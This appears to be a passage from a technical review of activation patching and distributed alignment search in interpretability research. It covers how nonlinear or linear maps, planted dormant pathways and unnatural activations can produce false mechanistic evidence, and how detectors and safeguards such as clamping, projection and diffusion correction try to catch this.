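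They proved under fairly weak conditions that, with no limit on φ, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also have enough units to represent the algorithm's variables in the right order.

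These conditions let the map work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so φ can encode which inputs the two runs had. φ⁻¹ can turn each combination of coordinates into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, because every output has some activation that produces it. The map then performs the algorithm, and the network only outputs the result.

Maps of this kind succeeded even on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on Pythia models for the name task, and it reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every step, whereas the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own ability.

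Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers. One small network judged whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal. Rotations easily found the intermediate comparisons, whether each pair was equal, in early layers but not in the third. Nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so their success did not show where the information was easy to use.

Testing on unseen prompts guards against this problem better than it guards against inflation, because the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that training on limited data will find one that generalises. When the test prompts contained names absent from training, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had partly memorised the names. But the random models had reached 100% on test prompts that reused the training names, so an ordinary split between training and test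 data was too weak. Restricting the map to rotations isn't a complete solution either, since Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

#### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Even an invertible linear map has more freedom than a rotation. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction v, which limits the effect. A general linear map can read along one vector, r, and write along another, s, provided that r·s = 1:

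patched state = h_B + (r·Δ)s

In the earlier example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), no rotation could produce an effect above 0.5. But if r = (1, 0) and s = (1, k), then r·s = 1, the patch adds (1, k), and the effect is k, which the researcher can make as large as they like.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that such maps can connect two directions that are unrelated in the model's computation. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other controls some output. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

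To demonstrate this, they invented a rule that no competent English model should follow: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". In Pythia-1B, they trained a rotation followed by a linear map applied to only two of the rotated coordinates. Patching one of these two coordinates made the verb's number follow the subject's gender far more consistently than a rotation alone could.

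The same kind of map also supported a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. To add 27 and 64, a model might compute whether the final digits add up to more than 9 and carry a one if they do. Patching the carry variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should then change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers could not find such a variable with rotations, but they did with the slightly more flexible map.

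Sutter and colleagues then moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. The prompts differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each group of prompts lay in the region that produced its own answer. Removing the plane found for the carry lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Other components could have compensated, but the small drop and the geometry together are good evidence that the model doesn't use the plane to carry the one.

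In these cases, the direction that controls the output can be active on real inputs and serve some other purpose, so the patched state may resemble one that the model reaches naturally from different prompts. A test for unnatural activations could then miss the false connection, because each direction behaves normally and only the link between them is new.

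## Tests with deliberately planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the natural mechanism, so nobody can measure how accurately a check identifies misleading ones. Liu and Chen avoided this problem by planting dormant pathways in language models. Because they could switch these pathways off, they knew which successful interventions had depended on them.

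### Building a known answer

Researchers had already built networks with known circuits to test interpretability methods. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench* that the tool Tracr can compile a short program into a transformer, but that most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained model. They instead trained 86 small transformers to follow a chosen circuit. The training swapped activations between inputs and penalised any change in the output when the swapped component was outside the circuit. This produced more realistic weights. But the swaps replaced whole components with values from real inputs, so the training doesn't rule out directions inside those components that only an unnatural state would activate.

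Liu and Chen kept the original weights of four pretrained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) and added 24 units to an MLP layer two or four layers after the place they intervened on. Each unit reads one direction u in the layer's normalised input x at the last token:

activity = ReLU(u·x − b)

b = largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt + a small margin

The margin is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of u·x. Every unit therefore outputs exactly zero on every benchmark prompt, so the model's answers to those prompts don't change. Half of the directions are among the 64 along which the layer's natural inputs vary most, so an intervention can activate these units by pushing too far along a natural direction. The other half are among the 200 with the least natural variation, and an intervention can activate those units only by going off-manifold. Once u·x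 exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation, the unit shifts the logit difference by about 3.

The pathways come in four families, which differ in what the new units act on.

| Family | What the new units do | Visible in single units? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Write directly to the residual stream | Yes, a unit that is always zero becomes active |
| Hijack | Drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer | Yes, the neuron leaves its natural range |
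| Distributed | Spread the same drive over 64 such neurons | Yes, some neurons leave their range |
| In-range | Spread a stronger drive over 128 neurons and clip each to its natural range | No, only the combination of values is unnatural |

Each of the two main tasks has two fixed answers. In the gender task, the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". Liu and Chen kept only prompt pairs that the model answered correctly with an absolute logit difference above 1. They then intervened on the residual stream with whole-state patches, mean-difference vectors at up to five times their natural size, and several kinds of DAS, some scaled up to four times. An intervention succeeds if it produces the other prompt's answer.

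Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the planted pathways on and off. If the logit difference is +2 with the pathways on and +0.5 with them off, the pathways supply 1.5 of the 2 points. Liu and Chen call this intervention pathway-dominated, because the pathways supply more than half of the logit difference. If the logit difference instead falls from +2 to −1, the answer flips, and Liu and Chen call the intervention a wrong-mechanism success. Every wrong-mechanism success is also pathway-dominated, because a change that reverses the answer must be larger than the original logit difference.

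### Distance from natural states

A patched state that lies far from natural ones is the obvious warning sign. Liu and Chen tested two simple measures of this at the patched location. The first is the distance to the nearest natural state. The second, local-PCA distance, fits a flat surface through nearby natural states and measures how far the patched state lies from that surface. Grant and colleagues had also used this second measure.

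To score these measures, they used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that in medicine, this is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a disease has a higher test value than a randomly chosen healthy person. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a higher value on the measure than a randomly chosen success of another kind. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

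On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family, worse than chance. Successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than successes that did not. On the agreement task, scores were similarly low in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B (0.20 to 0.47) and near chance in the two Pythia models.

The same measures do better when failed interventions are included. Across all interventions, local-PCA distance scored 0.65 to 0.84 at identifying those dominated by a silent, hijack or distributed pathway. Distance provides some information here because large pushes are more likely to activate a pathway. Among successful interventions, the relation reverses. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking shift, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. They did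 not test this explanation separately.

Local-PCA distance also misses states that go far beyond the natural range along the fitted surface, because they stay close to that surface. This can't fully explain its poor performance, since distance to the nearest natural state is large for such states and did no better.

The benchmark doesn't support reversing the detector and treating closeness as the warning sign either. That would require the detector to be reliably worse than chance, but the relation between closeness and false evidence disappears for agreement in the Pythia models and is the opposite across all interventions. It probably depends on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways.

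Grant and colleagues had proposed a test that also uses the model's behaviour. It takes the part of the patched state that lies off the local surface, adds it to other natural states, and checks whether the output changes. In a small synthetic network, at a threshold that caught 90% of pernicious cases, the test wrongly flagged 4% of harmless changes in the null space, compared with 93% to 100% for plain distances. In the language models the test was erratic, with AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.87 among successes. One possible reason is that a unit with a threshold may stay inactive when the same change is added to a state from a different prompt.

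### Clamping later units to their natural range

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), ignores how strange the patched state is. It measures how much of the answer depends on strange activity later in the network, and it needs only the model and some natural prompts:

1. Run natural prompts through the model and sort them by the answer they produce. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
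2. Apply the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference, LD.
3. Run the intervention again. This time, clamp every later neuron to the range recorded for that answer, layer by layer, so that each layer receives the already clamped output of the ones before it. Call the new logit difference LD_clamped.
4. Divide the loss by the size of a typical natural logit difference:

HPC = max(0, s × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD on natural prompts|

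where s is +1 or −1, the sign of LD. If an intervention gives a logit difference of 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and the typical natural value is 3, then HPC = 1. The intervention has lost as much support as an ordinary answer has in total.

Clamping gives the right result in Grant and colleagues' ReLU circuit, where adding one vector moved two class-B states into class A. The first state moved because unit 3 rose to 0.5. Unit 3 is always zero in natural class-A runs, so clamping resets it to zero and the score falls from 0.5 to 0. The second state moved because unit 1 was at 0.25, a value that also occurs in natural class-A runs, so clamping changes nothing. Projecting onto the convex hull had removed both effects.

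In the same circuit, natural class-A states activate unit 1 or unit 2 but never both. An intervention that set unit 1 to 0.25 and unit 2 to 0.5 would produce a score that no natural run reaches, and clamping would not prevent this because each unit would be within its range. The in-range family creates this situation on a larger scale.

Liu and Chen therefore also tried a version that projects each later layer's activation onto a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer, then clamps. The table gives the AUROCs among successful interventions, averaged over three random seeds for the three larger models.

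| Model and task | Clamping, three visible families | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.89–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.82–0.87 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
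| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.88–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.95–0.97 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The test's design partly explains the high scores in the second column. A silent unit has a natural range of zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation Liu and Chen used to label the interventions. They therefore treat the silent family as a sanity check and the in-range family as the informative test. For hijack and distributed pathways, the clamp has to cover every neuron. A stricter version that clamped only neurons almost never active in natural runs scored 0.51 to 0.77 on these two families.

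Intervening on the later activity adds information beyond measuring how unusual it is, because activity can be unusual without affecting the answer. When Liu and Chen measured how unusual the activity was but didn't clamp it, the AUROC for visible pathways was 0.86 to 0.99 over all interventions but fell to between 0.57 and 0.94 among successful ones.

The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking of the methods. When Liu and Chen pooled interventions from different runs, the detector's AUROC for visible pathways on GPT-2's gender task dropped to between 0.68 and 0.77. Repeating one GPT-2 run on different hardware lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66. Liu and Chen explain that runs with the same random seed are not exactly reproducible across hardware, partly because DAS training can produce different results. In Qwen2.5-7B,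 few interventions on the gender task succeeded, so its scores are based on a small part of the runs.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

The DAS training objective, which Tanyel and Ayvaz found to inflate effects, doesn't distinguish between routes to the desired answer. To measure how often it leads training to a dormant pathway, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways and counted the successes in which those pathways supplied more than half of the margin.

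A second version, restricted DAS, excludes the direction that DAS found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which activations at the patched location vary most. If the real signal lies in the excluded directions, any success must come from other directions. The table covers the three visible families.

| Model | Gender: DAS successes through a pathway | Agreement: DAS successes through a pathway | Gender: restricted DAS success rate | Share of those successes through a pathway |
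|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | Nearly 100% |

On the gender task, almost all of DAS's successes came from units that Liu and Chen had added. A researcher who saw only the success rate, around 90% in GPT-2 small, would have had no reason to doubt the result. On the agreement task, GPT-2's natural signal is strong, and DAS mostly used it. The outcome therefore depends on which route is easier to exploit, and Liu and Chen set the strength of the planted one. Their percentages measure how readily training takes an available shortcut and can't serve as estimates for networks without planted units. In-range pathways were harder to exploit and accounted for 6% to 25% of DAS successes on the gender task.

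A direction trained before the pathways existed could also give false evidence. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified model, then applied the direction at up to four times the normal strength with the pathways present. The visible families still dominated 31% to 77% of gender successes. Training could not have selected the direction for its effect on the pathways, so pushing too far along a natural direction was enough to activate them.

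Restricted DAS is harder to interpret on the agreement task. In the Pythia models it succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples, but planted pathways dominated only 20% to 51% of those successes. The natural signal for number apparently extends beyond the 32 forbidden directions. Success in a restricted subspace can therefore be genuine, but a researcher without the labels could not tell which successes were genuine.

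### Penalising unnatural later activity

Since the standard objective rewards any route to the answer, Liu and Chen added a term that makes unnatural routes costly. For each patched run, it measures how far later MLP activations lie from the subspace that natural runs with the desired answer occupy:

loss = DAS loss + 5 × average relative distance from the natural subspace

This was tested at one place in GPT-2 small. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty lowered the DAS success rate by 6 to 11 points, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The pathway-dominated share of those successes fell from 98.5–100% to under 5%. The natural mechanism had been available throughout, but training needed the penalty to use it.

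The penalty worked much less well when DAS could not use the natural mechanism. The success rate of restricted DAS fell from 52.5% to 41% with silent pathways, from 66% to 17% with hijack pathways, and from 34.5% to 30% with distributed ones. Planted pathways still dominated 92% to 100% of the remaining successes. If training has no natural route to the answer, using a planted pathway may still give a lower loss than failing, even with a moderate penalty. Liu and Chen advise against trusting results from restricted subspaces even with the penalty.

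DAS did not use in-range pathways in these runs even without the penalty, so the runs give almost no evidence about them. Liu and Chen also did not try the penalty on the larger models, where DAS used pathways more often on the agreement task.

### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied their detector to the same four models without planted units, adding the two-name task for three of them. They counted a successful intervention as suspicious if HPC exceeded 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. The standard methods were whole-state patching, mean-difference patching, DAS, and DAS mixed with random directions. Among more than 50,000 successful interventions, the suspicious share was at most 0.8% for every combination of model, task and standard method, and it was zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

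A low rate of flagged cases is reassuring only if the test would have caught real ones. Liu and Chen checked this by running the test on models with planted pathways, using interventions that had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. The test flagged 80% to 94% of these interventions when they worked through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% when they worked through in-range pathways.

This control sets very different limits on the two kinds of pathway. If natural pathways resembled the visible families, a flagged share of 0.8% and a detection rate of 80% would mean that about 1% of successes depended on them. If they were in-range, the same flagged share would mean that about 30% of successes could depend on them, even at the best detection rate of 2.6%. In several settings the test detected no in-range cases at all, so a count of zero there doesn't rule out any number of them.

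The one exception was restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. With the strongest direction of variation and the ordinary DAS direction forbidden, it succeeded on 154 agreement examples, and 49 of these successes (32%) were suspicious. With four directions of variation forbidden instead of one, 47 of 155 were suspicious. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, respectively. All these suspicious successes occurred at the last token in layer 20, where whole-state and mean-difference patches produced none and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808.

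The stricter test, which clamps only silent units (neurons that almost never activate in natural runs), flagged none of these cases, so the effect came from ordinary neurons driven beyond their usual range. The patched states were 2.5 to 7 times as far from the local surface of natural states as whole-state patches at the same place. About two-thirds of the cases remained suspicious when Liu and Chen projected later activity onto a natural subspace, and about half did when they projected it onto the local surface instead.

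Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. Later layers might also have compensated for the clamping, which would make the measured dependence wrong. The near-zero rate for standard interventions suggests that the test seldom raises false alarms on ordinary patches, but restricted DAS creates stranger states, so its false-alarm rate could be higher. Restricted searches also don't always produce suspicious cases. In Pythia-6.9B, the same search succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks without producing any.

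### What planted pathways can say about natural ones

The benchmark shows that if a strong dormant pathway exists, training will often find it, a high success rate will not reveal it, and clamping will usually expose it when single units leave their range. Only the checks in unmodified models provide evidence on whether ordinary training creates such pathways. Those checks are fair evidence that standard patches of the residual stream rarely depend on single neurons outside their range, at least for short template sentences in models of up to seven billion parameters. An exploratory run found the same, with 0 of 591 successes suspicious in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1 of 599 in its instruction-tuned version, although the prompts did not use the chat format.

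Liu and Chen measured each neuron's "natural" range only on the templates they intervened on. A neuron that leaves this range could take the same value on other text, so a flagged success might depend on a computation that the model uses elsewhere.

Their detector covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models only every second layer. It would probably miss the case that started the debate, the learned direction in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small. That direction works by changing where the name mover heads attend, and clamping later neurons does not affect those heads. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise found that changes in attention carried much of the excess effect of trained directions. The detector could therefore find almost no suspicious neurons even if there were many misleading effects of this sort.

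A pathway can also mislead without being dormant. Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment that reverses Liu and Chen's design. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add one neuron that equals −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves the same as the original on every input. But patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural makes it appear that changing the subject's gender changes the verb's number, even though the neuron affects nothing else in the model.

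The direction that controls the verb is active on ordinary sentences, so after the patch the later layers may be in much the same state as in a natural run that ends in "are". Clamping their activations to the range found in such runs would then change little, and HPC would be close to zero.

In that case the patch would not count as pernicious under Liu and Chen's definition, but the claim that gender controls the verb would still be false. Sutter and colleagues argue that real models often contain directions that separate inputs by some property but don't contribute to the behaviour under study. They found false features in Pythia-1B and Llama-3.1-8B without planting a neuron.

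## Methods for keeping interventions natural, and what they miss

Most proposed safeguards try to keep an edited activation close to the activations that real inputs produce. Researchers can choose a safer place to intervene, take the new values from runs on real inputs, correct the activation after editing it, or change the training objective. Each method removes some sources of false evidence but leaves others.

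### Where to intervene

Makelov and colleagues recommended patching the residual stream instead of activations inside an MLP layer, because the original signal cannot bypass a patch to the stream. In their GPT-2 small results, only the direction learned in the stream passed the nullspace/rowspace test, which supports this advice.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a condition under which a patch is safe. They call a set of activations a cut if the output depends on the input only through that set. The residual stream at every token position after one layer is a cut if the two prompts have the same length and their tokens line up. If a researcher replaces all of it with values from another run, all later computation matches that run, so no dormant pathway can contribute.

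Such a patch cannot show which token or direction matters, so researchers patch only one position or direction and lose the guarantee that the state is natural. Later layers then receive a mixture of two runs, and when only one direction is patched, the activation itself is a mixture, even at a cut. The last state before the output is a cut, yet DAS directions there usually had a larger effect than replacing the whole input. The suspicious successes in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B also came from patches to the residual stream. Patching the residual stream therefore does not keep a partly patched state natural.

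### Values from real runs

Zero ablation can put a component far outside its natural range. Mean ablation usually stays closer, but the mean can also be a value that never occurs, such as 0 when a network stores a two-valued variable as +1 or −1. Resample ablation avoids this because its values come from real inputs.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses resampling to test a whole hypothesis. The researcher states which inputs should be interchangeable at each component, then swaps activations among them. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. Activating a dormant pathway would usually disturb the output and so count against the hypothesis, whereas in ordinary patching it can look like success. But the test cannot refute the claim that a disconnected direction carries a concept the network uses, because swapping that direction's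 values never affects the output.

Liu and Chen describe causal scrubbing as a way to keep tests within the natural distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately create divergent states. Both descriptions can be true, because each value in a scrubbed network comes from a real run, but the values come from many different runs and there may be no single input that produces them all together. Liu and Chen also mention evidence that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. This is a reason to use prompts that differ in only one word.

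Optimal ablation replaces the component with whichever constant distorts the model's output least. It avoids blaming a component for damage that a badly chosen constant caused. However, nothing requires the best constant to be natural. Suppose the inputs to the three-unit network, whose output weights are (0, 2, 1), average 3. If a researcher ablates the second and third units together and minimises the squared error, any constants a₂ and a₃ that satisfy

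2a₂ + a₃ = 3

are equally good. The natural averages, 0 and 3, satisfy this equation, but so do 1.5 and 0, which produce the output entirely through the unit that is silent on real inputs.

### Projecting an edited state

Another approach is to make the edit and then move the result back towards natural activations. Besides projection onto the convex hull, which in the ReLU circuit removed a natural effect as well as a false one, Grant and colleagues describe projection onto the flat surface that local-PCA distance uses. Principal component analysis (PCA) fits this surface by finding the directions along which nearby natural states vary most:

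projected state = μ + QQᵀ(ĥ − μ)

Here ĥ is the edited state, μ is the mean of its natural neighbours, and the columns of Q are the neighbours' main directions of variation. Projection removes any part of the edit that lies outside the span of these directions, including a push along a dormant direction.

The three-unit network shows that projection can also create a false effect. Its natural states are all multiples of (1, 0, 1), so projection moves every patched state to the nearest point on that line.

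| Patch from the run on 5 into the run on 1 | Patched state | Output | Projected state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, disconnected | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Third unit, which carries the input | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Projection resets the dormant second unit to zero, as intended. But the first unit, which has no influence on the output, now appears to matter as much as the third. The first and third units always have the same value on real inputs, so projecting a state with a raised first unit also raises the third. An effect measured after projection may therefore come from the projection itself rather than from the edited direction. It is safer to measure how far each patched state lies from natural states and report results with and without the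 distant ones.

### Generative models of activations

A flat surface only crudely describes where natural activations lie. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) modeled the distribution of natural activations with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples in small steps. They trained the models on one billion residual-stream activations, recorded at the middle layer of Llama models processing web text.

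To correct a steered activation, they rescale it and mix it with noise ε:

noisy state = (1 − t) × steered state + t × ε

With t = 0.5, the mixture is half activation and half noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. More noise lets the model correct more, but also erases more of the original activation.

Luo and colleagues measured how closely activations that diffusion models generated from pure noise resembled real ones. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. For the one-billion-parameter Llama, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, while two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart. The diffusion model's advantage was smaller for the eight-billion-parameter Llama, where the distances were 5.93 for the diffusion model, 6.91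 for the autoencoder and 2.60 between real samples.

In tests on 500 sparse-autoencoder features, three personality traits and positive sentiment, the correction made steered text more fluent when the concept was expressed equally strongly. For the trait "evil", a steering strength of 3.0 with the correction gave the same fluency score as 2.0 without it. Sentiment steering improved further as Luo and colleagues used more compute to train the diffusion model. These results are good evidence that unnatural activations cause some of the damage from strong steering.

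They are much weaker evidence about what the network uses. The diffusion model has learned which properties occur together, so it may change properties that the researcher left alone, just as projection raised the third unit. It also alters activations that nobody has steered. Adding noise to ordinary activations and then removing it raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, though the autoencoder raised it by 0.20.

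Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each token separately, covers one layer, and uses the original activation only through its noisy version. A corrected state could therefore be typical of web text but impossible for the given prompt. They suggest that a high diffusion loss might identify unusual activations. This would let researchers check a state without changing it, but they did not test the idea.

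Fluent output does not require natural activations. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to move activations gradually towards a concept described in words. The training rewards suitable text and different movements for different concepts, but includes no term for staying near natural activations. In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, on concepts that were not in the training data, the method got a combined score of 1.015 out of 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 0.762 for prompting.

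Following a learned curve has a related limitation. Oozeer and colleagues measure the distance between activations by how much the output probabilities differ. In the ideal version of their method, moving in a direction that leaves the output unchanged adds no distance, so two activations that produce the same output through different pathways would count as the same point.

### Training patched states to resemble natural ones

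Grant and colleagues try to prevent unnatural states during the search for a direction. For each patch, the hypothesis determines which values the variables should have afterwards. They collect natural activations with those values and average them. The average, h_CL, is called a counterfactual latent vector. The counterfactual latent loss penalises the distance and the angle between it and the patched state ĥ:

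L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ·h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖‖h_CL‖)

L_total = L_DAS + εL_CL

The weight ε sets how much naturalness counts compared with producing the desired answer.

The squared distance shows how this loss opposes mixtures of disconnected and dormant directions. Suppose the patch should reproduce everything about the other run, so h_CL = h_A. With Δ = h_A − h_B, patching along a unit vector v leaves a squared distance of

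‖ĥ − h_A‖² = ‖Δ‖² − (v·Δ)²

This loss is smallest when v points along the natural difference Δ, so any tilt towards a dormant direction increases it. In the three-unit network, again patching from 5 into 1, the squared distance is 24 for the misleading direction and 16 for the faithful third unit. But it is also 16 for the disconnected first unit, because the loss is lower for directions that vary naturally, whether or not the network uses them.

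Grant and colleagues first added the loss to Boundless DAS on the price-judging task, in a seven-billion-parameter Llama-based model. With small values of ε, the patched states moved closer to natural ones while interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The dataset contained few natural activations with the required values, so they had to generate a matching text for every patch. Researchers cannot use the method this way if no real input has the combination of values their hypothesis predicts.

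They then tested a version that compares states only within the learned subspace and does not use the model's answers. They built artificial activations with two correlated features and sixteen dimensions of noise, then trained a small network to sort them into ten classes defined by the features.

| Training objective | Earth mover's distance from natural states | Interchange intervention accuracy |
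|---|---|---|
| Desired answer only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The distance fell by more than three-quarters, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Model selection may explain some of this drop, because Grant and colleagues kept the most accurate map in the first case and the map with the smallest distance in the second.

Maps trained with the counterfactual latent loss were also more accurate on new classes. Grant and colleagues trained maps on four closely spaced classes and tested them on four widely spaced ones, and vice versa. Across 30 training runs, accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. In this small setting, naturalness predicted how well a map generalised.

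None of these experiments tested whether the loss removes dormant pathways. The loss also does not distinguish between harmful and harmless divergence. The artificial network couldn't reveal the problem with disconnected directions, because it was designed so that the two features determined its answers.

### Matching the other run's output

Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that objectives like cross-entropy, which keep rewarding a more probable answer, make steering prone to overfitting. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, their alternative, CDAS, keeps the patching procedure of DAS but trains it to match the other run's probabilities for every possible next token. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched distribution P and the other run's distribution Q:

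JS(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖R) + ½KL(Q‖R), where R = (P + Q)/2

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero only when the distributions P and Q are identical, so if the other run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, CDAS penalises a patch that raises it to 0.99, while cross-entropy rewards it. CDAS also penalises patches that make unrelated words more likely.

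This removes the incentive to overshoot the other run's probabilities, but Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the average effect can still differ from the total effect of changing the input. CDAS can also inflate effects inside the network, as a squared error aimed at the total effect does.

CDAS also cannot distinguish between two routes to the same output, so its loss would be zero for the misleading direction in the three-unit network. The counterfactual latent loss depends only on the patched state. Liu and Chen's penalty on unnatural later activity applies to the computation between that state and the output, but they tested it only in GPT-2 small.

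### Subspaces that depend little on one another

Researchers can also find subspaces without using the network's output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* rotates the activation, divides its coordinates into blocks, and adjusts the rotation so that each activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every block. When a block contains a single variable, such as the previous word, many inputs share its value, so their activations lie closer together than they would in a block that mixes parts of several variables.

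The method starts with small blocks and measures the mutual information between them, which is how much one block reveals about another. It merges two blocks if their mutual information, divided by their combined number of dimensions, is above a threshold.

This method should either separate the directions that make up a misleading mixture or put them in the same block. Suppose a disconnected direction has a varying value a and a dormant direction is always 0. The values along their normalised sum and difference are then both a/√2. Each value determines the other, so the method should not leave the sum and difference in separate blocks. If it merges them, patching the resulting plane has no effect.

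Five tests of the method in GPT-2 small each changed a different known piece of information and measured whether the effect of patching was concentrated in one block. The score is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 when a single block has nearly all the effect. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best alternative. Without an adjustment for the size or variance of the blocks, that alternative scored higher than the method on two of the five tests.

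A concentrated effect helps researchers find variables, but an effect through a dormant pathway could also be concentrated in one block. The method also cannot separate parts that always vary together. In the three-unit network, it would have to merge the first and third units, although only the third affects the output. A researcher who steers by pushing a block beyond its natural values may also activate a dormant direction inside it.

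### Random controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. They had not corrected for the large number of regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI, in which probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends comparing each finding with what the same method produces when the relevant mechanism is absent.

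Researchers can randomise the whole network, reset a single block, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Each control tests a different explanation. Resetting a block tests whether the effect depends on what that block learned, while shuffling labels tests whether the search can find an effect without a consistent concept. Randomly rotating the activations takes little compute and can test claims about individual units, but it is much less useful for DAS, which can learn to undo the rotation.

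The control has to repeat the search, since a trained direction will nearly always beat an untrained random one. Makelov and colleagues' experiment with a random-weight MLP layer was a control of this kind. If a researcher runs B such searches, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of control searches with an effect at least as large) / (B + 1)

With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A researcher who searches 32 layers and reports the best one must do the same for every control.

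A finding can pass these controls and still depend on a dormant pathway, because training may have created the pathway, in which case a random network would lack it. Controls also cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a deeper problem than random error, because more data would not resolve it. It recommends reporting every remaining explanation and using more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

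### Natural states with unnatural consequences

Even a perfect method for keeping the patched state natural would not guarantee a natural mechanism afterwards. Suppose a network stores the same city at two token positions, as p and q. Both equal +1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. A later unit computes

ReLU(p − q)

The unit's value is always zero on these prompts. If a researcher replaces the entire state at the first position of a Rome prompt with the state at that position in a Paris prompt, then p = 1, q = −1, and the unit's value is 2. The patched activation is an exact copy of a natural one, so it passes any distance check at that position. The combination of the two positions is the first thing that is unnatural.

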